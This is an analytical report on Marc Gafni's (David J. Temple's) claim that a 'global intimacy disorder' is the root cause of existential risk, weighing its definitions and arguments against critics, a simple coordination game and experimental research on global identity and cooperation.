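# Marc Gafni's diagnosis of a "global intimacy disorder" behind existential risk

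## Who makes the diagnosis and where it appears

Marc Gafni, a philosopher and spiritual teacher, proposes a "global intimacy disorder" to explain why humanity is in danger of destroying itself. He holds that dangers as different as nuclear war, ecological collapse and uncontrolled artificial intelligence (AI) have one root cause: the world's people and nations have no sense of common identity, fail to recognize or feel for one another, and share no account of what is valuable. He argues that people in that condition cannot coordinate, and that global threats require worldwide coordination.

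Gafni developed the diagnosis with Zak Stein, a philosopher of education, and the theorist Ken Wilber joined them for the first book. They publish it under the pseudonym David J. Temple, as part of a philosophy they call CosmoErotic Humanism. This philosophy holds that value is a real feature of the universe rather than a human invention. As a remedy, they propose a new "Story of Value," a shared account of the universe, human identity and what matters.

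### Terms taken from other people

Much of the vocabulary is older than the diagnosis. "Existential risk" has had a standard meaning since 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied it to anything that could wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Gafni accepts the research that grew from this. In November 2022 he told the podcast host Aubrey Marcus, in *Toward A New Story*, that the "existential risk gang" were doing a good job. He repeated the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He also distinguished existential risk, in which the human story ends, from catastrophic risk, in which it ends for most people.

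Gafni and Stein add their own distinction between the "death of humanity," meaning extinction, and the "death of our humanity," meaning a future in which people go on living but lose their agency and much of what makes life human. Gafni gave Marcus the example of the web, where software constantly tests which sequences of content draw a given response from each user, so people may think they are deciding freely when they are not. In *Introduction from the New Book on "First Principles & First Values"*, Temple describes the end state as "subhuman forms of life." In the same text, Temple attributes the danger of extinction to nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and computing, and notes that warheads are fairly easy to count while AI and drones are hard to detect.

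The "death of our humanity" overlaps with existing research. Bostrom's definition of existential risk already covers more than extinction, and Ord's one-in-six estimate includes the risk of a dystopia from which humanity never recovers. But Bostrom and Ord ask whether the loss is permanent, while Temple asks whether people still have agency. A generation of manipulated people whose descendants later broke free might therefore count as an existential disaster for Temple but not for Bostrom or Ord.

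"Meta-crisis" is a name for the set of interlocking global crises (ecological, technological, political, cultural), on the assumption that they share underlying causes. *Metacrisis*, a survey of the concept's history, traces the idea to a 1970 Club of Rome document about a "meta-system of problems." The word itself, in roughly its present sense, goes back to a 2011 paper that blamed the financial, energy and climate crises on the way societies organize innovation. A 2015 anthology bringing together the work of Wilber and the philosopher Roy Bhaskar also used the word, and its editors wanted any account of the crises to include worldviews, meaning and spiritual life alongside economics and politics. Stein contributed a chapter.

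Daniel Schmachtenberger, who writes and speaks on risks to civilization, brought the word to a much larger audience through video interviews with hundreds of thousands of views. He also spread the term "generator function" for an underlying pattern that keeps producing new catastrophic risks, so that dealing with one risk leaves the source of the next in place. Examples include perverse economic incentives and the "multipolar trap," in which each party acts sensibly from its own point of view but together they produce an outcome none of them chose. No country wants a hotter climate, for example, but a country that makes large emissions cuts bears the cost whether or not others follow.

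Schmachtenberger's use of these terms is in tension with Gafni's. According to *Metacrisis*, Schmachtenberger argued that changes in culture or education may achieve little if they leave the coordination problem in place, because an AI company that became wise and cautious would probably lose its market to one that moved fast. On that view, the trap explains why better values do not win, whereas Gafni holds that a failure of intimacy underlies the trap. The two positions developed alongside each other, since Stein and Schmachtenberger co-founded the Civilization Research Institute and the Consilience Project, and the preface to the first Temple book lists Schmachtenberger among the colleagues whom later volumes will include.

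### The authors, the Center and the pseudonym

Gafni is an ordained rabbi with a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford. He has written more than twenty books, including *Your Unique Self* and the three-volume *Radical Kabbalah*. In June 2025 he told the process philosopher Matt Segall in *Infinite Intimate* that he works from three sources: inner contemplative experience, a mystical Jewish lineage centered on the Song of Solomon, and the hard sciences, which he reads "as texts of revelation." He leaves philosophers such as Charles Sanders Peirce and Friedrich Schelling to Stein.

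Stein has a doctorate in the philosophy of education from Harvard, specializes in human development and its measurement, and wrote *Education in a Time Between Worlds*. In a 2022 article he described the meta-crisis as a generalized crisis of education, made up of interwoven crises of meaning, sense-making, capability and legitimacy, and he placed the most pressing problems "in our heads." Wilber created Integral Theory, which fits science, psychology and religion into one framework and treats every subject as having an inner side as well as an outer one. Anyone trained in that theory will look for an inner counterpart to arms races and market failures, and the intimacy disorder could be that counterpart.

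All three men cofounded the Center for World Philosophy and Religion, a think tank led by Gafni and Stein in a large old house in Vermont. Gafni told Segall that its founders called it the Center for World Spirituality in 2010, because "we were being appropriate," then the Center for Integral Wisdom, and finally chose the present name because they wanted religion to be "front and center." Gafni gave no dates for the later changes. Stein (2018) signed *Love in a Time Between Worlds* as co-president of the Center for Integral Wisdom, and the Temple preface of October 2023 uses the current name, so the last change probably came between the two.

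The Center's stated mission is to address existential risk by articulating a shared Story of Value, and it openly treats such a story as the answer. Gafni told Segall that he and Stein remind each other daily that they are "not an intellectual think tank" but a group of religious activists and world philosophers determined to get the new story into culture. He also called the premise "radically empirical," a stronger claim that needs evidence from outside the group.

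David J. Temple is a pseudonym that, according to the introduction to the first Temple book, exists to enable "ongoing collaborative authorship" at the Center. Gafni and Stein are the primary authors and name other writers project by project, as they did with Wilber for that volume. By early 2026, the Center's standard note on the pseudonym listed Wilber as an equal partner with Gafni and Stein. The shared pseudonym makes it hard to tell who wrote a particular sentence, and the introduction switches from "we" to "I" at one point. In *Value Cracked Open*, a podcast episode, Gafni and Stein (2026) joke about "David" as an absent friend who has been reading Genesis and who apparently picks up notes left under the porch door.

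### The phrase in dated texts

The ideas behind the diagnosis appeared in print before the phrase became prominent. In his 2018 essay, Stein argued that a planetary society had formed around the absence of any shared metaphysics, and that the resulting vacuum of meaning left people exhausted and alienated. He proposed to fill it with a "cosmo-erotic humanism" that treats love as a universal force like gravity, and he credited the project to a group that included Gafni, Wilber and Schmachtenberger.

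The earliest firmly dated use of "global intimacy disorder" found so far is on the page for Marcus's podcast episode, from 30 November 2022. Marcus quotes Gafni as saying that the "root cause of the meta crisis is a global intimacy disorder," and adds Gafni's chain of reasoning from global challenges through coordination to a shared story. Gafni states the diagnosis without hedging, which suggests that he had been using the phrase for some time.

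*CosmoErotic Humanism*, an undated paper by Gafni and Stein, may be older. They write that humanity stands between dystopia and utopia. They trace this position to a "global intimacy disorder" and the paralysis of action that results from it, and then to a collapse of the shared stories from which people once learned who and where they were. They mention work under way at the Center for Integral Wisdom, so the paper may predate the Center's change of name. This is weak evidence, because the Center's website also carried the paper under the newer name, and someone may have left the old name in the text.

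The book *First Principles and First Values* followed in 2024. A review draft from spring 2023, quoted in a reader's notes published as *cosmoerotic humanism*, already had forty-two propositions but was titled *First Principles and First Values of Evolving Perennialism*. Temple signed the preface in Vermont in October 2023, and an episode of Gafni's *World Philosophy and Religion Podcast* introduced the finished book to listeners on 7 April 2024. The book's introduction mentions the "global intimacy disorder" in passing, as one of two conditions of the present moment, the other being "unregulated exponential technologies." The phrase is more prominent in publicity for the book. The description of the CHEK Institute's podcast episode about it, *Dr. Marc Gafni*, opens with a planet "suffering so deeply from a global intimacy disorder."

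A second edition followed in 2025 under the title *Homo Amor Manifesto*, after Temple's name for the new kind of human being that the philosophy is meant to bring about. Two of Gafni's students, Wouter Torfs and Stephanie Valcke, wrote the foreword. They had studied with him for eight years and count him in the company of Plato and Aristotle. Rufus Pollock, who leads a neighboring project called Second Renaissance, is also sympathetic. In his notes on *First Principles and First Values*, he finds its starting point, that something is badly wrong and that culture and worldview must change, largely identical to his own project's. He could hold this view without accepting that failed intimacy is the root of existential risk.

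In June 2025, while Israel and Iran were at war, Segall asked Gafni in a dialogue whether "the intimacy crisis" was what kept the two peoples, who he thought were defending fairly similar values, from resonating with each other. Gafni did not answer directly. He accepted the depth of the Sufi tradition, then said that the present problem was a regime that funds Hamas and Hezbollah, and he declined to treat the two governments as morally equivalent. Later he returned to the theme, recalling that when he lived in Israel he had invited people linked to Hamas to study religious texts with him. He used the diagnosis to describe what a lasting peace would need, but explained the war's immediate causes in ordinary political terms.

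The wording has kept changing. In an episode of the podcast *Conversations with David J. Temple* released on 30 October 2025, Gafni and Stein call the meta-crisis a "Planetary Attention Disorder," by which they mean a global intimacy disorder rooted in the dysregulation of attention. The undated paper had rooted the disorder in a collapse of shared stories. In an episode of the same podcast from 13 May 2026, Stein asked how evolutionary selection, which for so long had led to more life, could produce a species able to destroy itself and the biosphere, and he described the meta-crisis as "species suicide." He said the question had come out of discussions of generator functions with Schmachtenberger and others at the Civilization Research Institute.

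### Its place among the forty-two propositions

The diagnosis takes up a small part of the book. Proposition 2 divides existential risk into the death of humanity and the death of our humanity. Propositions 3 and 4 describe two "shocks of existence." The first is the discovery that each person dies, and the second is the discovery that the species could cause its own extinction. According to Proposition 6, there are at least seven links between the collapse of value and the growth of existential risk.

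The central claim is Proposition 8, that a global intimacy disorder is the root cause underlying the generator functions of existential and catastrophic risk. This proposition takes up four pages in the 2025 edition, and Proposition 9 takes up fourteen. Proposition 9 lists thirteen expressions of the disorder as forms of alienation. Win/lose metrics come first, so the rivalry that Schmachtenberger would count among the generators of risk is a symptom in Temple's scheme. The list also includes the loss of a shared story, which the undated paper had placed among the causes.

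Propositions 10 to 40, which take up about two-thirds of the space given to the propositions, set out the theory of value. They cover what the basic values of the universe are, how human beings can know them, and why evil and pain do not refute them. The book returns to danger only at the end, where Proposition 41 presents "TechnoFeudalism," the rule of a few over everyone else by digital means, as the default future, and Proposition 42 offers CosmoErotic Humanism as the response. The titles of these two propositions refer to the death of our humanity but not to extinction.

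In the preface, Temple calls the propositions "telegraphic" and writes, "We are not making our full arguments here," leaving those to longer volumes. Gafni has since published books under his own name, including one in 2025 on AI and the death of our humanity. The Temple podcasts released in May 2026 still carried a notice that formal statements would appear in forthcoming volumes. In one of them, Gafni told Wilber that the next Temple book would deal with how anyone can know that value is real. He also said he had about fifty candidate definitions of value, which Stein was waiting to see cut to five or ten.

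## What the disorder is and why it is called the root cause

Temple's diagnosis depends on a definition of intimacy that covers nations and institutions as well as couples. In the introduction to the first book, Temple writes it as an equation:

Intimacy = Shared Identity x [Relative] Otherness x Mutuality (Recognition + Feeling + Value + Purpose)

Shared identity means the parties see themselves as belonging to one larger whole, as members of a family do. Otherness means they remain distinct. This otherness is only "relative" because, in Temple's view, a deeper common identity always lies beneath the differences. Mutuality has four parts. The parties recognize each other, which for Temple means paying attention to each other. Each feels what the other feels and can tell that the other does too. They value the same things, and they work toward the same goal. Temple regards recognition and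 feeling as incomplete on their own, so two people who understood each other perfectly but wanted different things from life would not be fully intimate.

"This is not math," Temple writes, and describes the equation as an attempt to capture something a simple sentence could not. It works better as a checklist of what has to be present than as arithmetic, which would imply that two parties could become more intimate just by becoming more different. Gafni does not treat the signs as fixed. When he recited the equation to Segall, he replaced the first multiplication sign with the words "in the context of."

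Fusion does not count as intimacy because it removes the otherness. A person who hands over all judgment to a partner or a movement has fused with it, even if the relationship feels warm. Temple applies this distinction to politics and warns that a homogenized world order could lead to totalitarianism, "the terror of fusion and transparency." A global intimacy disorder is therefore not the lack of a world government or a uniform culture.

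### From molecules to companies

Temple holds that the definition fits every level of the universe, and Gafni told Segall that he and Stein had given "about 450 applications" of it. One is the water molecule, in which two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom form a new whole while each remains a distinct atom. Temple sees both shared identity and otherness in this, and says the atoms recognize one another because they "choose" where and how to fit together. Temple also counts their attraction as feeling, a common field of "meaning and concern" as value, and the potential of the new chemical as purpose. Temple says this description of atoms holds "not poetically, but literally."

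Chemists explain the bond by how the atoms share electrons, and they can predict its angle and strength without assuming that atoms feel anything. Temple predicts nothing different, so water illustrates the definition but gives no evidence for it.

The company example is closer to the diagnosis, because it shows intimacy failing. A large firm needs divisions, but Temple argues that they can work together only while they also share the firm's identity. When a division develops an identity that sets it against the others, its people start to treat internal dealings as contests, and the shared identity weakens further. Temple writes that every organizational consultant knows this.

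But the rivalry may come first and produce the separate identities. If head office pays bonuses to whichever division earns the most, managers have a reason to hoard customers and information, however attached they are to the firm. A new bonus scheme might then do more good than a new sense of belonging. The same doubt applies to Temple's argument about the whole world.

### The argument of Propositions 6 and 8

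Proposition 8 starts from two generator functions, which Pollock quotes in his notes. The first is the "success story" of modern culture, in which people measure their worth by winning contests that others lose. Temple blames this story for an economy that uses up the planet, and for arms races and other multipolar traps. The second is fragility. Temple distinguishes complex systems, such as a rainforest or a human body, which organize and repair themselves, from complicated ones, such as an airplane or a financial instrument, which cannot. Temple writes that global civilization is complicated because its parts "cannot feel each other."

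Temple then looks for a cause underlying both. Intimacy depends on "allurement," the attraction of parts to one another. When parts lose that attraction or become alienated, they fall into win/lose rivalry, which produces fragile systems.

Pollock doubts the first step, because people had collective-action problems long before modern culture. Hunter-gatherers hunted large herbivores to extinction, and people in ancient Mesopotamia damaged their ecosystems. Medieval kings may have been as violent as anyone today, but they had no nuclear weapons. Pollock prefers an explanation that combines old human tendencies such as greed and hatred, institutions that make them worse, and the much larger population and technical power of the present. Temple could answer that the hunters and the kings lacked intimacy too. But the disorder would then be very old, and it could not explain why the danger became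 existential only in the twentieth century, which technology would explain better.

*Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, from Schmachtenberger's project Civilization Emerging, also describes two generator functions, one of them the fragility of complicated systems, but it traces them to "the relationship between choice and causation." It adds that both involve technology, without which people would not have the power to cause existential risk. Close colleagues started from much the same patterns and arrived at different root causes, which suggests that the patterns alone do not point to intimacy.

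Proposition 6 adds seven links between the collapse of value and existential risk. In Temple's view, there can be no global coordination, and no political will to meet global challenges, without a "universal grammar of value," meaning basic values that everyone shares but expresses differently. People cannot make sense of events together without some agreement on first principles. Open societies collapse if value is not at the center of public culture. Without a shared story, polarization grows uncontrollably and complicated systems dominate the world. Only higher values that both sides accept can restrain win/lose rivalry.

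Pollock accepts the link to polarization but thinks various factors are involved. This is a serious qualification, since a missing story could contribute to polarization without being necessary for it. The links also complicate Proposition 8, because rivalry and complicated systems are attributed to missing intimacy there but to missing value in Proposition 6.

Gafni's remarks to Segall suggest how he would connect the two. He said that intimacy always rests on shared values, which are the first thing he discusses with any couple he works with. On that account, the loss of shared value underlies the loss of intimacy, so the intimacy disorder is not the deepest cause. The publisher's description of a June 2025 paperback under Gafni's name instead presents the modern success story as both a cause and an expression of the disorder. Such a loop is possible, since rivalry can weaken trust, which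 can encourage more rivalry, but then neither would be the root cause.

### The thirteen forms of alienation

The thirteen expressions in Proposition 9, all headings in the 2025 edition of Temple's book, fall roughly into four groups, although Temple does not group them.

| Area | Expressions of the disorder |
|---|---|
| Economy and institutions | Win/lose metrics; complicated systems dominating complex ones; externalities; the gap between the elite and the "masses" |
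| Knowledge and public life | Alienation between ways of knowing; alienation from sense-making; polarization; TechnoFeudalism |
| Value and meaning | Alienation from a shared story; alienation between values; alienation from the "field of value" in which all life is supposed to take part |
| Inner life | Alienation from ourselves; alienation from past, present and future |

Both generator functions are on this list, so it is hard to tell whether "global intimacy disorder" names a separate cause or the thirteen problems collectively.

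Temple's criticism of win/lose metrics allows for healthy competition, which takes place within "I–Thou relationships," in which each side treats the other as a person. Two tennis players, for example, can both try hard to win and both hope to play again next week. Pollock asks for examples that distinguish healthy from destructive competition. The diagnosis needs them because two companies racing to develop a drug could be competing in either way, and Temple would have to tell which before knowing how the race ends.

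In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. For example, a factory that dumps waste in a river saves money but harms people downstream. In an overview of Temple's cosmology, an essayist who shares much of Temple's outlook summarizes the chapter as describing nations and institutions alienated from externalities and long-term consequences. In Temple's terms, the factory's owners do not recognize or feel for the people downstream. Economists usually describe the problem as a missing price, and a tax on the waste could change the owners' behavior without changing their feelings. Temple might reply that voters and politicians first have to care enough to pass the tax. That is a fair point about taxes, but winning a vote requires much less concern than the four kinds of mutuality do.

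Temple's evidence for the loss of a shared story includes anecdotes from American schools. One of the authors asked roughly 150 students at Exeter Academy whether they would be obliged to feed someone they detested if the two were stranded for good on a desert island and she was injured and couldn't feed herself. The overwhelming majority said emphatically that nobody could ground such an obligation in an objective moral principle. At the Bronx High School of Science, most students balked at saying that Hitler was bad and Mother Teresa good.

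Guest lecturers chose the questions in these stories and reported the answers from memory. The questions also tested whether students believe morality is objective, and that opinion may not predict whether they would feed the injured woman. To support the diagnosis, Temple would need evidence that people who doubt that morality is objective cooperate less.

### Does the story come first?

Temple looks for the root cause of existential risk in intimacy and value, rather than in treaties or machines, because of a three-layer model of society. Infrastructure is the built environment and technology that meet people's material needs. Social structure consists of laws, contracts, business models and governments. Superstructure consists of worldviews, stories and values. Temple grants that the three are "mutually interdependent and continually co-arising," then writes that superstructure "must be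 understood as the root cause of society's formation," but gives no argument connecting the two statements. If each layer shapes the others, only evidence about particular changes can show which layer changed first, and the answer may differ from case to case.

Temple also infers from this priority that changing the story is the most effective way to change society. But the cause of a problem isn't always the best place to act on it. A sprinkler may be the best answer to a fire that started in the wiring. Gafni told Segall that new laws and new technology, such as better ways of finding bioweapons in wastewater, are necessary but cannot meet the meta-crisis, and that "only some version of superstructure will work." If new laws and technology are necessary, though, a new superstructure is not enough by itself either.

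The obvious rival explanation is materialist, and Temple's model comes from that tradition. An endnote credits Jürgen Habermas's reworking of historical materialism and the vocabulary of the anthropologist Marvin Harris. Harris usually gave priority to infrastructure, arguing, for example, that India's taboo on killing cattle lasted because farmers needed living animals to pull plows and supply dung for fuel. Segall similarly contrasted Gafni and Stein, who want to change history through a new story, with Karl Marx, who wanted to change it through the means of production.

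A materialist could explain existential risk without mentioning intimacy. On this view, states that burned coal and oil and built powerful weapons gained an advantage over states that did not, and a culture of winning spread because it suited the winners. Some of Temple's own sentences fit this account because they give material change a leading part. Temple writes that "technologies and societal evolutions" moved culture away from value, and that civilization has been heading for a planetary transformation "since the first plow."

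The Cold War gives some evidence about which account fits better. The United States and the Soviet Union had opposed ideas about property, religion and the direction of history, yet each built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. This suggests that their military position mattered more than their stories. Temple can reply with Proposition 8, which says the success story dominates both open and closed societies "albeit in different forms." That may be true, but a story defined broadly enough to include both Soviet communism and American capitalism could include almost any two rivals.

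Medieval Europe poses the opposite problem for Temple. Its rulers shared a religion that placed value at the center of the universe, yet they often fought one another. But many historians think British campaigners ended their country's slave trade in 1807 largely on moral grounds, while it was still profitable. Stories can evidently be strong causes, but none of these cases shows that they are the root of the other two layers.

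### Atoms, feelings and inner knowledge

Temple uses "intimacy" for both a chemical bond and the love between parent and child. Temple calls intimacy both continuous and discontinuous, meaning that the basic pattern is present at all levels but the experience differs greatly between a cell and a person. Temple therefore does not claim that molecules have human emotions, but does attribute a "proto-desire" to subatomic particles. Parts forming wholes at every level does not establish that they have a feeling in common.

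Temple argues from pattern to feeling using a method called "anthro-ontology," based on the idea that people can learn what reality is like by examining and "clarifying" their own inner experience. The method has seven steps. According to the overview of Temple's cosmology, it begins with deep introspection, and the search for parallels across cultures or in biology comes only afterward. Gafni demonstrated it for Segall by asking what the word "awareness" does in the body and answering, "Not much." He took this as a reason to think that the true self consists of desire as well as awareness. He also argued that the human need to feel welcome in the universe shows that people are welcome.

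The essayist defends the method against the charge that it projects human qualities onto nature. The argument is that human beings are products of the universe, so if similar patterns recur at different scales, inner experience may reveal something about the rest of the universe. But inner experience could also mislead. Many people long to live forever, for example, but that does not show that they will.

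Another difficulty is that people's inner experiences can conflict. *A Philosophical Assessment of the 42 Propositions*, an essay credited to Frank Visser and ChatGPT, asks who is right if one group's inner experience reveals a loving universe and another's reveals an absurd one, and finds no criteria in the propositions for deciding. Visser founded Integral World, a website for critical discussion of Wilber's philosophy. Temple calls the basic axioms premises rather than "conclusions of philosophical argument subject to refutation." A metaphysician can take that position, but it is hard to reconcile with Gafni's claim that the Center's premise is "radically empirical."

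*First Principles, First Scandals?*, also credited to Visser and ChatGPT, argues that allegations about Gafni's own conduct, which he denies, weaken his authority on intimacy. Visser grants that there is force in the reply that an argument's merit does not depend on who makes it.

### What would count against the diagnosis

The essayist's second piece, *A Threefold Cosmological Critique*, is more critical of the definitions. Temple lists intimacy, relationship and harmony as separate first principles, but the essayist sees them as aspects of one process and asks when anyone would need to notice harmony without the other two. The cosmologist Brian Swimme groups all three, along with gravity, under a single power he calls allurement. If Temple cannot separate intimacy from relationship or harmony, a "global intimacy disorder" may mean little more than that the world's people do not get along.

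The essayist also objects that Temple makes intimacy good by definition. Temple calls closeness that erases a person's individuality "fusion" and destructive striving "pseudo-Eros," so intimacy itself can never do harm. Temple can fairly answer that the equation included otherness from the start, but intimacy and fusion are hard to tell apart in practice. Temple gives the human body as an example of intimacy, yet the essayist points out that its cells have given up much of their autonomy. People who lived that way would seem to have abandoned themselves or been coerced. A nationalist movement raises the same problem, because its members may share a strong identity, care about one another and have a clear purpose, and be more dangerous to outsiders as a result.

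Competition may not be a symptom of the disorder. Swimme treats the struggle between predators and prey as part of how species evolve, and the essayist notes that the sizes of stars, earthquakes and forest fires are also distributed very unequally. These distributions can be explained without a loss of intimacy. The essayist suggests that domination may be a basic feature of the universe rather than a failure of value, but does not think this makes it good.

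The essayist sees no way to definitively falsify Temple's principles, and Visser finds few falsifiable statements among the propositions. Because the disorder has thirteen expressions, it can fit very different outcomes. Temple can call it polarization if a country becomes more divided, or fusion if the country unites behind one leader. If the country stays united and free but the gap between rich and poor grows, the thirteenth expression applies.

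Researchers could make the claim testable by measuring intimacy separately from the problems its absence is supposed to cause. Before negotiations begin, they could ask citizens and officials of rival states how far they identify with the other side, understand its fears and share its aims. They could then check whether the answers predict lasting agreements better than trade, military balance or the ability to inspect each other's weapons. If the answers did not improve the predictions, it would be hard to keep calling a lack of intimacy the root cause.

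## Whether global coordination needs shared intimacy

Gafni connects intimacy to survival through a chain of requirements, which he has stated in at least two versions. In November 2022, Marcus quoted him as saying that global challenges require global coordination, that coordination requires resonance, and that resonance requires intimacy, "which can only be sourced in a shared global story of value." In June 2025 he added a step, telling Segall that resonance requires coherence and coherence requires intimacy. He said that without the whole sequence "we actually don't have a chance."

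That conclusion follows only if every link is necessary. If one is merely helpful, people without a shared story would find coordination harder but could still manage it. Adding coherence to the argument introduced another link that might not be necessary, and Gafni did not tell Segall what coherence contributes that resonance lacks.

### The links one at a time

The first link in Gafni's argument, from global problems to the need for coordination, is the strongest. Gafni told Segall that every existential risk is a global problem. Such risks do endanger everyone, but sometimes one country could avert them alone. A single country could deflect an asteroid, for example, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it. Smallpox, however, could spread again from any country that still had it, so ending it by 1980 took cooperation between governments on both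 sides of the Cold War. Climate change and arms races are more like smallpox, so many of the dangers Gafni has in mind do require coordination.

Gafni doesn't define resonance in either version. Segall used the word for what ought to happen between two peoples with similar values, and plenty of coordination happens without resonance in that sense. The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, has helped hostile countries exchange letters because each of them gains from common rules. Mail is an easy case, though, since a country gains little by being the only one to break the rules. A country can gain by cheating on emissions or weapons agreements, so in those cases either feeling for the other side or inspections might help each party believe the other's promises.

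Coherence seems to mean parts holding together as a whole. Temple writes that when nations share an identity and a field of value, this produces "a new coherence out of which arises mutuality of purpose." But Temple's definition of intimacy already includes shared purpose, so it is unclear whether nations must agree on a goal before they can cohere or come to agree on one afterward.

The last link, from intimacy to a shared Story of Value, is partly true by definition, because Temple defines intimacy as including shared value. But people can share values without sharing a story. The philosopher Jacques Maritain reported from the debates around the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that people with opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why. No country voted against the declaration in 1948, although eight abstained, including the Soviet Union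 and Saudi Arabia. The declaration was not binding, so it is better evidence of agreement on principles than of coordinated action.

### A grammar, federations and a symphony

Temple's remedy starts with the "universal grammar of value" called for in Proposition 6. The term compares shared values to a language's grammar, which people can share and still say different things. Temple insists that these values must be real, because otherwise the new story would be a fiction that some people impose on the rest.

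The comparison with grammar also suggests a weakness, because people can use a common language to threaten each other. Abraham Lincoln observed in 1865 that both sides in the American Civil War read the same Bible and prayed to the same God. To act together, people who share a grammar must still agree on what to do when their values conflict.

In politics, Temple rejects a "homogenized globalism" and proposes "global federations" of strong, distinct nations and religions. People would keep their regional and cultural loyalties within a wider loyalty to the world. Temple calls the result a "Unique Self Symphony," using Gafni's term "Unique Self" for each person's irreducible individuality. In this metaphor, every nation, religion and person plays a different instrument, but they all share the same underlying music.

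The authors' proposed steps toward this are mostly cultural. Temple hopes to inspire a movement like Existentialism or Romanticism, and Gafni told Segall that the group has to be "the new Florentine Platonic Academy," after the circle of Renaissance philosophers. Marcus's listeners hear that the change begins with how they see themselves and their place in the world.

Gafni's most practical proposal is for opponents to study sacred texts together, which he says he once suggested to people linked to Hamas. He thinks outsiders must engage with Islam's own theological schools, such as the Mu'tazila and the Ash'ariyya, and that answering militants with science and pop culture makes militancy more likely. He joked that earlier interfaith dialogue failed because it brought together Jews who didn't believe in Judaism and Christians who didn't believe in Christianity. He argues that serious study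 shows readers that even supposedly unchanging traditions have changed, and that studying together creates intimacy between the readers.

This could well build trust among the people in the room. Gafni did not explain how that trust would reach a defense ministry. Temple's introduction does not specify who would join the federations, what powers they would have, or what would happen to a member that rejected the grammar. Time is also a problem, because Temple expects that life as we know it will probably end within two generations without a new worldview at the center of culture. The Renaissance, Gafni's model for such a change, lasted much longer.

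### Concern and enforcement in a simple game

The following game, invented for this report, illustrates what mutual concern can add to coordination and what can replace it. Two rivals, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing, for example by halting or continuing work on a new weapon. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
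| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B restrains (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both restrained.

Suppose A cares about B and counts each point of B's as *w* points of its own. If B restrains, A's total is 3 + 3*w* for restraint and 4 + *w* for racing. If B races, the totals are 1 + 4*w* and 2 + 2*w*. In both cases restraint gives A the higher total when 2*w* is greater than 1, so A must weigh B's payoff at more than half of its own, which is a lot to ask of hostile states. Both sides must care this much, because if only A does, A restrains and gets 1 while B races and gets 4.

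A penalty can have the same effect. Suppose inspectors catch every racer, and each one loses *p* points. Racing then scores 4 − *p* instead of 3 if the other side holds back, and 2 − *p* instead of 1 if the other side races. Any penalty above 1 makes restraint the better choice for both sides, even if neither cares about the other. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 2.

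Concern and penalties can also work together. The penalty has to exceed 1 − 2*w*, so it must be above 1 for a rival that gives the other side's payoff no weight, but only above 0.5 for one that gives it a weight of one quarter. Intimacy helps in this game but isn't necessary, because a large enough penalty works without it.

The rivals still have to agree to the inspections. Selfish rivals have a reason to agree if inspections cost each side less than 1, because an enforced agreement gives each of them 3 instead of 2. But if each side cares only about beating the other, *w* is −1. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then equally good, since both leave the rivals level, and neither side gains by signing. Temple's criticism of win/lose thinking is sound here. But to gain from an agreement, each side only needs to care somewhat more about its own welfare than about the other's defeat, which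 is far less than intimacy.

### What experiments have found

Psychologists and economists have studied whether people who identify with humanity cooperate more. Their results are relevant to whether a wider sense of "we" produces cooperation, although they did not set out to test Gafni's claim, and identification is only part of what Temple means by intimacy.

Buchan and colleagues (2011), in *Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation*, recruited members of the public in Argentina, Iran, Italy, Russia, South Africa and the United States. Participants who identified more strongly with the world as a whole gave more to an international fund, even after the researchers allowed for how much each person expected others to give.

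Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2023), three members of the team, analyzed the same experiments further in *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels*. The team had recruited about 200 people per country. In the global part of the experiment, each person divided 10 tokens among a private account, a local account and a world account. The researchers doubled tokens in the local account and shared them among four neighbors, and they tripled tokens in the world account and shared them among twelve people in three countries. Each token given to the world account returned only a quarter of a token to the giver but created three tokens in total. Each person would finish with 10 tokens if everyone kept everything, and with 30 if everyone gave everything to the world account.

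People with the strongest global identity gave the world account 1.77 more tokens than people with the weakest (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 2.55). They also gave more in the local and national versions, which fits Temple's view that a worldwide identity need not weaken closer ties. The link between global identity and global giving was strongest in Iran and not significant in Russia. *Local Reasons to Give Globally*, a 2017 paper with a separate two-country sample, reported a similar link, but its statistical model explained only about 6 percent of the variation in giving, even with country, income and local identity included.

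These are correlations, and people who are already generous or hopeful may both identify with humanity and give more. Grimalda and colleagues estimated that expectations of other people's generosity accounted for 40 percent of the link between global identity and global giving. Those expectations were often wrong, and people with a strong global identity misjudged worldwide giving by more than other participants did.

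Cooperation may also strengthen intimacy, whereas Gafni's chain runs from intimacy to coordination. *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* (Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani, 2025) reports an experiment in which 171 groups of six people played twenty rounds of an online game. In each round, players could keep a coin or invest it in the whole group, and in two of the three versions they could also invest in their own subgroup of three. Players who initially felt closer to the whole group than to their subgroup were more likely to invest in the whole group in the first round. After that, successful cooperation strengthened identity, and identity faded as cooperation declined.

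Incentives mattered even though players in all three versions began about equally close to the whole group, rating their closeness at about 90 out of 100. When the whole group was their only investment option, players chose it 68.1 percent of the time. Adding the option to invest in a subgroup cut this to 44.7 percent, and raising the reward for success in the whole group from 2 coins to 2.5 brought it back to 60.7 percent. The "global" group was only six people from Western countries playing for small sums, so the percentages may not carry over to nations.

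Attempts to make people identify with the whole world have had little success. In *Attempts to Impact Global Citizenship Identification*, Reysen, Katzarska-Miller and colleagues (2021) reported eleven experiments, mostly with students in Texas, none of which significantly raised identification with global citizens. In one, 373 students read either about the Earth as a spaceship with a common fate or about how a thermometer works. Global citizenship ratings then averaged 4.67 on a seven-point scale in the spaceship group and 4.59 in the thermometer group. Some of the other experiments, including one with only 53 participants, were small enough to miss a modest effect.

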